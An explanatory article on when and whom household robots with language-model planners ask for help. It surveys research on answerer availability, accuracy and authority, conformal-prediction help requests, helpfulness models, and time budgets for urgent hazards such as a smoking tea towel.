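# Who answers a household robot's request for help

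## What does a robot need from the person it asks?

A household robot does chores in a home, such as wiping a table or putting away laundry. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes how engineers used to steer robots by hand, program fixed paths, or train them with rewards. In many newer designs, a general AI model selects the robot's next action. It may be a language model, which learns from large amounts of text, or a vision-language model, which also takes in camera images. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports that household robots increasingly use vision-language models as planners.

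These models bring much everyday knowledge to a chore, but they also make mistakes with complete confidence, so designers often have the robot stop and ask a person. A help request is a message in which a robot asks a person for information, permission, or a physical act. The answerer is whoever responds. Engineers have put much work into deciding when the robot should send the request, and less into how people receive and answer it.

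### How a robot plans a chore, and why it asks

The robot has a fixed library of skills, each a small program or trained behaviour with a name in plain words. The model turns an instruction into a sequence of these skills. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give their rubbish-collecting robot five: go to a named place, detect a named object, pick it up, put it down, and "help", which sends a request to a human operator. The model names a skill, the robot runs it, and the model receives a report of success or failure before naming the next. Engineers write most of this setup in ordinary prose. The prompt for the planner in *HELP* (2025) describes the model as an assistant that divides household tasks into subgoals for a home robot, then gives a few examples.

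A language model on its own can easily choose a step that sounds reasonable but can't work in the room. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SayCan, an early language-model planner, therefore combines a score for how relevant each skill is to the instruction with a score for how likely it is to succeed in the robot's present situation. SayCan's successor, Inner Monologue, added feedback from the surroundings after each step.

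A person may still have many problems to sort out, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken gripper. Hasegawa and colleagues describe a robot that drops an object off the edge of a table, does not detect the fall, and keeps trying to find and pick up the missing object. Failures are more likely during long chores because each additional step can go wrong.

A robot can ask for help only if it registers that something is wrong, as *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) points out. Current planners can be poor at this. In *PAIR* (2026), a small open vision-language model directed a household robot without direct access to the state of the appliances. It read 109 of 111 timer and temperature values correctly from displays, but recognised only 9 of the 119 movement and picking steps that the robot had completed. Designers also can't simply rely on a model's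 stated confidence. When Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, had six open models diagnose failed grasps in simulation, one model rated its confidence at 50 out of 100 every time. Another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These are small models and frontier systems may do better, but the result supports Pathak and Krishna's recommendation to base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy.

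### A spray bottle and a tea towel

Two situations show how much can hang on the reply.

A robot is cleaning a bathroom where the tiles are wet with bleach. Its next step is to spray them from a bottle that has no label. Water would be harmless, but an acidic limescale remover would react with the bleach and give off chlorine gas. If the robot puts the bottle down and waits, the worst result is a half-cleaned bathroom.

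A tea towel is lying against a hot ring on the hob and has begun to smoke. Waiting is dangerous because the towel could catch fire before anybody reads a message.

The two cases differ in their time budget, which is how long after the robot's request an answer can still prevent harm. They also differ in the default action, which is what the robot does if no answer comes. Leaving the task undone is a good default for the bottle, but for the towel it lets a fire start.

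In either room, the robot could ask for information, permission or a physical act. "What is in this bottle?" is a request for information, which is useful only if it is correct. "May I turn off the hob under your pan?" is a request for permission to do something the robot can already do. Somebody who knows very little can give permission, provided that the decision is theirs to make. "Please take the towel off the hob, I can't grip it" is a request for a physical act, which requires either someone in the room or teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere controls the robot's body through its cameras and a headset or controller.

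A robot runs into trouble when it needs information but asks for permission. If it asks "Is it all right to spray this?", the resident may hear only a request for permission and call back "yes, go ahead", which tells the robot nothing about whether the chemicals are dangerous. Pathak and Krishna's results suggest that models tend to ask this sort of question. The two models whose wording they examined closely never asked an open "what went wrong?". In 97% of the cases where the robot could not find an object, one model asked the person to confirm a cause it had already picked, and the other did so in every question it asked. A person can easily say yes to such a question without checking anything.

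### Four conditions for a useful answer

A reply helps only if someone receives the request, pays attention to it, has the authority to decide, and knows something relevant that the robot does not.

A robot first needs the person to receive its request, which won't happen if it speaks aloud in an empty flat. The office robots in *VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues, 2024) can look for the nearest person and speak to them, or post the task to a cloud service that people and other robots join through an app. The robot also needs the person's attention. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest person may be in the middle of a conversation, and that someone else would then be a better choice. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, warn that frequent or badly timed requests frustrate people and produce alert fatigue. Receipt and attention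 together make up availability, the probability that a given person responds within the time that matters. Some roboticists model availability from how busy and how helpful a person tends to be.

The robot's own slowness uses up some of the same time. In a trial with 19 volunteers, Ahn and colleagues had a robot ask a bystander to move two chairs that blocked its path. The robot that asked always finished its task, but it took more than 15 minutes, compared with 5 for a version that gave up, and it spent over 65% of that time waiting for a language model in the cloud. The trial used 2024 hardware and software, but any delay before a robot reports something urgent, such as a smoking towel, still leaves people less time to respond.

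How much authority the person needs depends on the request. As a rough rule, the more immediate the harm, the less it matters who gives the order. A guest who has never been in the kitchen before can tell the robot to turn off a hob with a burning towel on it, but doesn't have the authority to tell it to empty somebody else's bottle.

Of the conditions a helper must meet, knowledge has the best experimental evidence. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran a browser game in which one person wrote a robot's help request and others tried to act on it. Two groups received the same requests, but only one saw reference information, such as the names of robot parts. The informed listeners succeeded in 76.2% of trials and the uninformed in 47.9%. Better wording also seems to help somewhat. When language models wrote the requests, informed listeners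 succeeded in 73.9% of trials and uninformed listeners in 57.5%, though Ekpo and colleagues collected the two sets of requests separately and claim no causal advantage for either. The listeners could not ask questions, which made the game harder than helping a robot in a kitchen.

Players in the game could make up for some missing knowledge by exploring, because a room's name appeared once they walked in. But they could not learn the invented names of the robot parts ("Vornak", "Torvin") by looking. Similarly, walking over to an unlabelled bottle in the bathroom reveals little about what is in it, unless the resident remembers filling it.

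Two measures describe how good an answerer's knowledge is. Accuracy is the probability that a response, once given, is correct. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the answerer says it is safe to go on. An answerer can have high accuracy and still have a high miss rate. For example, if nine bottles in ten are harmless, a person who always says "fine" is accurate 90% of the time and has a miss rate of 100%.

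The candidates for the job differ in which condition they are likely to fail:

| Answerer | The unlabelled bottle | The smoking towel |
|---|---|---|
| Adult resident | May remember what is in it | Can act at once, if at home and awake |
| Child | Can probably only guess | May be nearest, and should stay away from the heat |
| Guest | Unlikely to know | Can turn off the hob as well as anybody |
| Relative by phone | May know the household's habits | Can authorise, cannot reach |
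| Company's remote operator | Sees only what the cameras show | Can move the robot's arms, once connected |
| Another machine | A sensor might detect fumes | A smoke alarm can confirm; a connected hob might switch off |

Designers often prefer the last of these. Ahn and colleagues have their robots ask other robots before people, to keep the whole system as autonomous as possible. Sometimes the robot itself already has the answer. Pathak and Krishna found that a simple classifier could identify why a grasp had failed with 99% accuracy from the force sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper, while no classifier got above 55% from camera images. When they gave the force data to the six models as ten lines of text, four of them began to diagnose failures more accurately than they would have by always guessing the most common cause. A robot has little reason to interrupt a resident with a question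 about something its wrist sensors have already measured.

### KnowNo and the person who is always right

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, the best-known work on robots that ask, developed at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. The paper's usual example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

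KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question over the five, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. These scores are unreliable on their own, so Ren and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set a cut-off from N example situations (400 in their experiments) for which they know the right option. For each example, they compute κ = 1 − (score of the right option). The user chooses a tolerable failure rate ε, and the method takes q̂, the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N quantile of the κ values. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. Suppose q̂ is 0.8 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3. Both clear the cut-off of 0.2, so the robot asks. If only one had cleared it, the robot would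 have gone ahead with that option. The options kept include the right one with probability at least 1 − ε, however bad the model's scores are, as long as new situations come from the same distribution as the examples.

That guarantee is about the shortlist. To extend it to the chore, Ren and colleagues need the person to choose the right option whenever it is on the list and to halt the robot whenever it is not. Their proof rests on "the assumption of accurate human help", and they also assume in their experiments that the human helps faithfully. They say that their setup does not consider human error, which they leave to future work. Their notation represents the person as a function that takes in the shortlist and returns one of its members, so it cannot represent silence or "I don't know".

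In a trial with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo aimed for 85% success, asked for help in 67% of cases, and produced a correct plan in 87%. At most 33 of those 87 percentage points can have come from cases without a question, so at least 54 depended on a person's answer. If a random half of the requests had gone unanswered, success would have fallen to 60% or lower, below the 62% that the same language model reached by never asking and always taking its top-scoring option. This comparison is a little unfair to the robot that asks, because an unanswered request leaves the bowl on the counter, while a wrong guess may put metal in the microwave. One would still want the robot to ask about the bottle, but with the towel, the advantage of asking depends almost entirely on someone being there to answer.

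Some planners from 2025 and 2026 keep the assumption. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) retrains the language model so that fewer options pass the cut-off and the robot asks less often. When it does ask, the user still selects the correct action or the robot halts. In Hasegawa and colleagues' system, the operator does the job by remote control and then types a report, which the planner treats as the new state of the room. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) presents a planner that asks whether an obstacle is passable and stores the reply as a yes-or-no belief.

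Others have begun to relax the assumption that the person always answers correctly and clearly. Pathak and Krishna scripted a human who names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time, and gives a wrong one 5% of the time. They also tried more natural phrasing, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", in place of the exact words of the listed option. With that phrasing, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%, which suggests that a robot may misunderstand even a person who knows the answer.

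Real people also give short answers. The robot agent in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) learned with a simulated user whose answers averaged 30.2 words, then worked with a human whose answers averaged 4.3. It succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with the human and 29 with the simulated user. This small loss arose mostly where the short answer did not identify which of several similar objects the human meant.

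Jiang and colleagues go furthest, criticising earlier work for treating human input as uniformly beneficial. Their robot learns to predict from past interventions when a person's help is likely to lead to progress. In training, if nobody answers an alert, the robot gains a point if it stays stuck, because it was right to ask, and loses a point if it gets moving by itself. But this robot is built to explore tunnels, and its supervisor's job is to watch it. Pathak and Krishna's setting is much closer to a household, but their scripted human always replies.

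Designers are becoming less likely to assume that the answer will be correct, but most still assume that an answer will come. They rarely address authority, because the person who replies is usually the one in charge: the user who gave the instruction, the supervisor or the operator. Ahn and colleagues' robot is an exception because it asks whoever is nearest. They assume that this person can do anything the robot might ask, which is a safe assumption when the task is moving two chairs.

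## How can a robot work out whether a person is worth asking?

A robot that can't assume people will answer, or answer correctly, needs to estimate how likely each is before it asks for help. Roboticists were working on such estimates long before they used language models as planners. They did most of this work in offices and tunnels, and some of it applies to homes better than the rest.

### Availability, accuracy and the cost of asking

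Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, studied a robot that sometimes gets lost while travelling around an office building, for instance because a crowd interferes with its sensors. Giving every robot its own supervisor would be impractical, so this one asks people in the offices it passes. They can tell it its location but don't give it directions.

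The robot describes each person with three numbers: availability (α); accuracy (η), measured only when the person answers; and the burden of asking, which covers the person's time and the nuisance of the interruption.

These numbers go into a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when the robot can't be sure of its true situation. The robot keeps a belief, which is a list of possible situations with a probability for each. Every action can change the situation, earns a reward or a penalty, and produces an observation that updates the belief. A solver works out a policy, a rule that picks an action for each belief to collect the most reward over the whole task. Rosenthal and colleagues add asking as an action and treat the reply, or the silence, as an observation. Suppose the belief is split evenly between being outside the kitchen and outside the lab, and somebody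 tells the robot "the lab". If people in both places are equally available and right nine times in ten, the robot can be about 90% sure it is outside the lab.

A robot can average ten readings from a noisy sensor, but Rosenthal and colleagues assume that asking a person ten times produces the same answer each time. If nobody replies, their robot takes the best action that doesn't involve asking.

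One method counts a request as a bother only if the person replies, on the grounds that somebody who ignores a request wasn't bothered by it. The robot can therefore try people who rarely answer. That assumption is harder to accept in a home, where a robot that speaks aloud at three in the morning disturbs the resident whether or not they reply.

The robot won't know anybody's availability or accuracy at first, so it has to learn them while it works. It starts with a guess, then sometimes follows its best current plan and sometimes acts at random so that it can learn about people the plan would never ask. Silence lowers its estimate of a person's availability, and a reply raises it. A reply that agrees with the robot's own belief about its location raises its estimate of the person's accuracy. The robot recalculates its plan only when a statistical test shows that the replies no longer fit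 the old estimates.

Rosenthal and colleagues tried this in a small simulation with five locations and two people. One destination added 10 points to the robot's score, the other subtracted 10, and each reply subtracted 1. The two people's true availabilities were 0.70 and 0.40, and in one example the robot estimated them at 0.67 and 0.41. It needed between 1,000 and 2,000 runs to get that close. While learning, it averaged about 3.0 points a run, while a robot given the true values from the start averaged 5.6. A household robot that got stuck three times a day would need most of a year to collect a thousand runs.

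They also modelled part of a real building with 37 offices, using availability data from a survey of its occupants. In the model, the robot's best plan was to take a longer route past people who were more likely to be in their offices. They worked this out on a map, so the result doesn't show how often a robot on that route would get help.

The estimates can also settle on the wrong values. If the robot isn't sure which of two offices it is standing outside, and nobody answers, it lowers its estimate for both occupants, even if one of them always answers. This is a smaller problem in a home, where the robot can usually tell whom it is talking to. A bigger problem is that the robot grades each answer against its own belief. That is reasonable for a location, since a robot often has a fair idea of where it is. But a robot that asks about an unlabelled bottle may have no idea what is in it,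 and so no way to grade the answer.

### Busy people and unhelpful people

Rosenthal and colleagues' model gives each person a single availability, so a resident who ignores the robot while cooking and helps it after dinner would appear as somebody who answers half the time. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) separates how helpful a person generally is from how busy they are now and how often the robot has been asking.

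The data came from an online game run during the pandemic. Each of the 140 participants played an IT administrator who walked between rooms in a virtual office to maintain computers, usually under time pressure. A mail robot sometimes stopped them and asked them to lead it to a room. Participants led the robot to the right room in 29.3% of the 1,260 requests, gave no response in 45.3%, and pressed a button to decline in 21.3%. The remaining 4.1% were mistakes, such as agreeing to help and immediately telling the robot to stop following.

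Nanavati and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here h is the person's general helpfulness, which the robot can't observe directly and which averages zero. Busyness, b, is the shortest time the person could take to reach their next task, divided by the time they have, so it is 0 for somebody on a break. The last term, ρ, is the share of the robot's last five encounters with the person in which it asked for help.

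With these coefficients, an average person on a break helps about 49% of the time, however often the robot has asked before. If they have just enough time to help and still finish their own task (b = 1/7), they help 24% of the time when the robot asked in one of the last five encounters and 11% when it asked in all five. The raw data did not follow the curve this smoothly. Differences between people were larger than these effects. On a break, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 92% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less helpful would help 8% of the time.

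The robot needs to model both the person and the situation. When Nanavati and colleagues tested the full model on new people, it was right 78% of the time about whether they would help. A version that used only information about the person was right 71% of the time, and one that used only information about the situation was right 70% of the time. Both were barely better than always predicting that nobody would help, which was right 69% of the time.

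The researchers then gave the model to a robot that starts by assuming a new person is about average and updates this after each encounter. Because it tracks its uncertainty, it may ask somebody partly to find out what they are like. In a second study, 100 people each played the game with this robot and with one of two simpler ones. The full model's robot asked 7.8 times per game on average, while the simpler robots asked 9.6 and 10.4 times. It still received slightly more help, and people turned down about four of its requests, compared with six or seven for the simpler robots. It also reached a few more correct rooms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

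Nanavati and colleagues counted wrong help as no help because it was so rare in the game, and they leave expertise and inaccurate help to future work. This is fine for a lost mail robot, which loses only a little time by following somebody to the wrong room. They also point out that a robot that learns who is helpful will keep going back to the same people. Because people already tend to expect more help from women, the robot could add to women's load. They suggest penalising the robot for repeatedly asking the same person, and a family might well want that setting.

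### Refusals that an explanation can change

People sometimes refuse because they think the robot could do the job itself. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a system built for this situation, which negotiates with a person over who does each step of a chore. In one trial, the robot asked a participant to cut open a package, and the participant told it to use the scissors itself. The robot explained that it couldn't and offered to fetch the scissors. The participant then agreed to do the cutting.

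MICoBot uses a language model to estimate from the conversation how likely the person is to agree to help. To decide who should do a step, it estimates how long the robot and the person would each take. It multiplies the person's time by ten, because their effort is worth more than the robot's, and divides the result by the probability that they will agree. A step that would take the person five seconds therefore counts as 50 if they are certain to agree, 100 if the probability is 0.5, and 1,000 if it is 0.05. The robot's time includes a large penalty for steps it often fails.

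Yu and colleagues tracked this estimate through one trial. After two refusals in a row, it fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. A "thank you" also raised it slightly.

In the main experiment, 18 people sat on a couch in a mock apartment, free to do their own work, while a wheeled robot with an arm worked across the coffee table from them. Each person did one of three chores twice, once with MICoBot controlling the robot and once with a plain language model controlling it. The chores were emptying a package into a bowl, assembling a toy car and packing a gift box. MICoBot completed 78% of its trials and the plain model 28%. People initially accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests, and 86% after it had negotiated with them. For the plain model, acceptance rose only from 70% to 75%.

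The willingness estimate probably contributed little to MICoBot's success. When Yu and colleagues removed it in simulation, the success rate fell from 63.75% to 62.5%, over 80 trials of each version. MICoBot's main advantage was that it had learned which steps the robot could manage. The plain model failed all six gift-box trials, in which it had the robot try to put on the lid or cut the tape itself. Yu and colleagues also report that the willingness estimates were off by 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they compared each estimate with the share of requests the person had already accepted in that trial, which doesn't test how well the estimates predict the next reply.

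Yu and colleagues also assume that people can do every step perfectly, and they told participants to finish any step they agreed to. MICoBot therefore estimates something close to α and treats η as 1. That assumption may be safe for opening a package, but the person beside the unlabelled bottle may be willing to answer and still be wrong.

### Learning from what happened after people helped

Jiang and colleagues train their tunnel robot on the results of help rather than on people's willingness to give it. Whenever a person redirected the robot in the training data, the researchers measured how much new ground it covered afterwards. From this the robot learns to predict a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 for its current situation, and it also learns to predict how well it would do alone. It sends most of its alerts when it expects to make little progress alone, and in those situations it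 is more likely to send one when it expects help to work.

They tested this first on simulated novices and experts, which they built from the recorded choices of 27 real operators. The comparison was a robot with a fixed rule that sent an alert whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10. Both robots had the same amount of help on offer:

| Simulated helper | Area explored, fixed rule | Area explored, learned alerts | Recovery time, fixed rule | Recovery time, learned alerts |
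|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 190 m² | 217 m² | 101 s | 41 s |
| Expert | 199 m² | 232 m² | 71 s | 29 s |

The robot with learned alerts and a novice helper explored more than the robot with the fixed rule and an expert helper. In this simulation, asking at the right moment mattered more than having a better helper. However, the simulated helpers always responded at once, which real people do not.

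A robot that learns from results can also give people credit they haven't earned, because it might have freed itself without their help. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average when it had help, so people were contributing.

Twenty people then supervised Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, on an outdoor course. They did three ten-minute sessions: one with no alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned alerts. During each session, they also had to check the labels on objects the robot had photographed. The robot explored 678 m² with learned alerts, 596 m² with the fixed rule and 569 m² with no alerts. It sent 10.7 learned alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rule, and 63% of them led to help and then progress, compared with 47%. Participants also rated their workload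 lowest with the learned alerts. Most participants were novices, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the robot would treat an expert differently.

This approach could work for many household chores, because a robot that asks someone to open a stuck drawer can see a moment later whether the drawer is open. It works less well for questions about safety. If a resident tells the robot not to spray and it puts the bottle down, nothing happens that would show whether the resident was right.

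### The unlabelled bottle in numbers

Even with good estimates of α and η, the robot has to weigh them against what could go wrong. In the bathroom, it can spray the bottle without asking, put it down and leave the tiles unfinished, or ask. Suppose it obeys any answer it gets and puts the bottle down if there is none. Let p be the probability that spraying would cause harm, H the cost of that harm, D the cost of leaving the task undone and c the cost of asking. The expected loss from asking is then:

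c + (1 − α)D + α[p(1 − η)H + (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))D]

The robot always incurs the loss c, and it also incurs D if nobody answers. The square brackets contain the losses that can follow an answer. The first is the harm when the bottle is dangerous and the person says it is safe. The second is the loss from leaving the bathroom unfinished when the person says the bottle is dangerous, whether or not they are right.

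This example uses made-up values of p = 0.05, H = 1,000, D = 10, c = 1 and α = 0.9, which make harm a hundred times as bad as an unfinished bathroom.

| What the robot does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Sprays without asking | 50 |
| Puts the bottle down without asking | 10 |
| Asks somebody who is right 95% of the time | 5.1 |
| Asks somebody who is right 80% of the time | 13.1 |

For the more accurate person, the 5.1 consists of 1 for asking, 1 for the times nobody answers, about 2.3 for dangerous bottles that the person calls safe, and about 0.9 for the times they say to stop. For the less accurate person, dangerous bottles called safe contribute 9 on their own. Asking and putting the bottle down are equally good when the person's accuracy is about 0.86, so in this case even a person who is right four times out of five is not worth asking.

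A person's availability matters less than one might expect. If the person is right 95% of the time, asking is worthwhile even if they answer only one request in six, because silence leaves the robot no worse off except for the penalty for asking. If they are right only 80% of the time, higher availability makes the outcome worse, with an expected loss of 11.2 for somebody who answers one request in ten and 13.3 for somebody who always answers. With this person, a robot as good as MICoBot at getting people to reply would do more harm than one that gave up after the first silence.

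Pathak and Krishna use a similar calculation for robots that have failed at a task and must either act on their own diagnosis or ask. They set a penalty of 1 for a correct repair, with 10 added for a wrong one, and a penalty of 3 for a question. With their scripted human, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. If the penalty for a question is 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. They then told six vision-language models the penalties and let them choose whether to ask. None adjusted properly as the penalty for a question rose from 1 to 10. Three asked every time, and another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. A designer who wants a robot to weigh these penalties should probably do the calculation in ordinary code and give the model the result.

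### What the formula leaves out

A person can also answer "I don't know", which the formula doesn't include. Pathak and Krishna's scripted human is right 80% of the time, but most of the other replies are useless rather than wrong. If the robot treats a useless reply like silence and puts the bottle down, the penalty for asking this person is about 6.4, compared with 13.1 for someone who is right equally often but wrong the other 20% of the time. A robot should therefore make it easy to admit ignorance, for example by offering "not sure" alongside "safe" and "not safe".

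The formula also uses the same η for both kinds of mistake. Someone who calls every bottle safe would be right 95% of the time in this example, but asking them would cost about 47.

A person's η can vary from question to question because it also depends on what the robot tells them. When Ekpo and colleagues had people connect two robot parts, those who didn't know the parts' names did better if the request also described the parts' shape or colour. The bathroom robot could likewise say, "There is bleach on the tiles. Do you know what is in the white bottle without a label?" If it asks only "Can I use this bottle?", a resident who knows what is in the bottle may still give the wrong answer because nobody has mentioned the bleach.

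Timing is missing too, because D stays at 10 however long the robot waits. That is about right for a half-cleaned bathroom, but with the smoking tea towel, the harm from doing nothing grows every second. If the robot can turn off the hob, it should do that first and then ask.

In Nanavati and colleagues' data, busy people became less likely to help as the robot asked more often, so a trivial question today can lower α on the day the robot finds the bottle. A fixed c of 1 accounts for the interruption but not for this later drop in α.

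The hardest value to estimate is η for rare dangers. A robot can estimate availability fairly easily because it knows straight away whether somebody replied. To estimate accuracy, it also has to find out the truth, and in the cases that matter most, it rarely will. If one unlabelled bottle in twenty is dangerous, a resident could answer correctly dozens of times without the robot learning much about how well they recognise danger. The break-even accuracy is 0.86, which means missing 14% of dangerous bottles. To be 95% confident that the resident does better than that, the robot would need to see them judge 20 dangerous bottles without a miss. That would take about 400 bottles, or nearly eight years at one a week, and somebody would have to check what was in each.

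A manufacturer could collect answers from thousands of homes and reach that number much sooner. But this would give an average over many people, and the bathroom robot's decision depends on whether this resident remembers filling this bottle. Without such a record, the designer has to guess η. With the penalties used here, the robot should put the bottle down without asking if the guess is below 0.86.

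## What happens when nobody is home, or the person is busy?

A household robot will often work in an empty home, and at least one manufacturer advertises this. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), published when the robot maker 1X opened orders for its humanoid household robot NEO, told owners they could leave it a list of chores, set a time and "come back to a cleaner space every day". NEO can also do chores while its owner relaxes nearby, but a robot that runs on a schedule has to handle problems that arise while the owner is out.

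### An empty home

When a home is empty, nobody is there to physically help the robot. The owner can still give permission by phone, and can give information, but only from memory or a photo.

The possible harm also changes when nobody is home. If the robot mixes bleach and limescale remover, the chlorine gas hurts nobody unless some is left when the owner gets back. But a fire can do more damage, because nobody is there to notice it and put it out.

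When a robot hits an ordinary problem and nobody can help, how much it finishes depends largely on what it does next. Suppose an owner leaves ten chores, and each has an independent 10% chance of needing a person. On average, a robot that stops at the first problem and waits will finish 5.9 chores, while one that sets the problem aside and starts the next chore will finish nine. Either robot will finish all ten without help only about one day in three.

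The robot can also ask some of its questions before the owner leaves. If the bathroom is scheduled for ten in the morning, the robot could look it over the evening before and ask about the bottle while the person who filled it is relaxing at home. This interrupts the person once, briefly, and the robot doesn't need anyone to answer a phone the next day.

### How office robots look for help

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBot delivery robots have no arms, so they need a person to press lift buttons for them. The roboticists there had to plan early on for times when no helper was around. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) worked out how long a robot should wait at the lift for a passer-by, who would barely be inconvenienced by pressing one more button, before it goes to an office and interrupts somebody.

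Rosenthal and Veloso first surveyed 50 people about when they would want a robot to come and find them. When somebody might already be at the place where the robot needed help, participants said it should look there first 60% of the time for the lift and 80% of the time for the coffee machine. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4% would come from anywhere in the building. They were less willing to help again after an unnecessary trip. If they had walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if they had found somebody who could have pressed the button. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, but Rosenthal and Veloso also mention earlier work in which office workers did leave their desks to move chairs out of a robot's way.

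The robot therefore goes to the lift first and waits for a limited time. If nobody helps, it estimates the cost of trying each office:

cost = T + α[A + w(B + hU + (1 − e)(F + R)) + (1 − w)R] + (1 − α)R

T is the cost of travelling to the office, and α is the probability that the person is in. A is the cost of asking them, and w is the probability that they agree, which depends on how busy they are and how recently and often they have helped. B is the cost of their walk to the lift. Somebody is already at the lift with probability h, and U is the cost of having fetched a person unnecessarily in that case. The helper succeeds with probability e, and F is the cost if they fail. R is the cost of trying somebody else.

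In principle, R includes the same calculation for every remaining office, which soon takes too long to compute. Rosenthal and Veloso replace R with a large constant and send the robot to the office with the lowest total. If the robot gets no help there, it crosses that office off its list and recalculates. They report that the robot finishes tasks sooner this way than by waiting at the lift indefinitely, while limiting how many people it disturbs.

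The method works less well in a home because it relies on having somebody else to ask. A CoBot gives up only after visiting every office on its list. In a flat with one resident, the list has one name, so R is just the penalty for leaving the chore undone.

### How long an answer takes

A person who is out can still get a message, so the robot needs to know whether an answer can come soon enough. Five things have to happen within the time budget. The request has to reach the person, who has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do, and then somebody or something has to act on the decision:

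delivery + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until harm

In the towel example, time can run out quickly. The times below are made up and assume that the robot sends a photo to the owner's phone and asks whether to turn off the hob.

| Stage | Phone in the owner's hand | Phone in a coat pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Noticing | 3 seconds | 15 minutes |
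| Understanding | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Deciding | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Robot turns off the hob | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Total | 35 seconds | More than 15 minutes |

If a towel will catch fire in a minute, only an owner who already has the phone in hand will answer in time. Noticing the request can take anywhere from seconds to a whole night, and the robot has less influence over this stage than any other. A clearer photo may help the owner understand the problem a few seconds sooner, but only once they have taken out the phone.

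With the bottle, either owner is quick enough, because an answer that comes after lunch still lets the robot finish the bathroom that day.

### When to stop waiting

Experimenters often give the robot a fixed waiting time. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), Bajones, Weiss and Vincze told participants that the robot would wait 30 seconds for a response and then return to its charging station. The robot in Banerjee, Silva and colleagues' *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) waited two minutes and then left. Limits like these are fine when a missed answer wastes only the robot's time.

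Where harm is possible, the robot has to stop waiting while its default action can still prevent it. If harm is T seconds away and the default action takes d seconds, the robot can wait at most T − d seconds. When a pan of soup is boiling dry, the robot has a reason to ask before turning off the heat, because doing so may spoil dinner. If the pan will burn in five minutes and the robot needs 30 seconds to reach the hob and turn it off, it can wait four and a half minutes for an answer. In the towel example, waiting has no benefit, so the robot should turn off the heat at once.

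When the robot asks for permission, it should normally treat silence as a no. Otherwise, an owner who left their phone in a coat pocket would be counted as agreeing to every request. But stopping can be unsafe, for example if the robot is halfway down the stairs with a basket of laundry.

Car makers have to decide in advance who takes over when the automation reaches its limits. SAE J3016, an industry standard, sorts driving automation into levels partly on this basis. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) explains that at Level 2 the driver has to watch the road and be ready to step in immediately. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car issues a request. A Level 4 car may also issue a request, but it must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond.

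A robot that works in an empty home needs something like the Level 4 arrangement. If its only protection against a kitchen fire is a message to the owner's phone, it is like a Level 3 car with nobody in the driver's seat. One solution is to sort chores by what the robot can do on its own when something goes wrong. It can fold clothes while everyone is out, because it can always put the clothes down. It should leave anything involving heat until somebody is home, unless it can reliably switch the heat off itself.

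### Choosing a moment to interrupt

A person at home may be busy. Banerjee and colleagues built a robot that tries to judge this with its own cameras and a laser scanner. It estimates which way the person is looking and how they are holding their arms, and it looks for nearby objects such as a book, a cup or a phone. A classifier labels the person as interruptible or not twice a second, and the robot approaches once the label has been "interruptible" for 2.5 seconds.

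They tested it on 42 people aged 21 to 29, who built wooden structures in a mock factory. During breaks between builds, most sat on a couch and half used their phones. The robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building task. For a third of the participants, it approached after a random wait. For another third, it used the classifier to time its approach. For the rest, a hidden person watched the robot's video and chose the moment.

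| Who chose the moment | Average wait before approaching a busy person | Median time from request to help | Requests made during a build | Median requests ignored per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 17 s | 48 s | 41% | 1.5 |
| Classifier | 46 s | 21 s | 32% | 1 |
| Hidden person | 176 s | 12 s | 4% | 0 |

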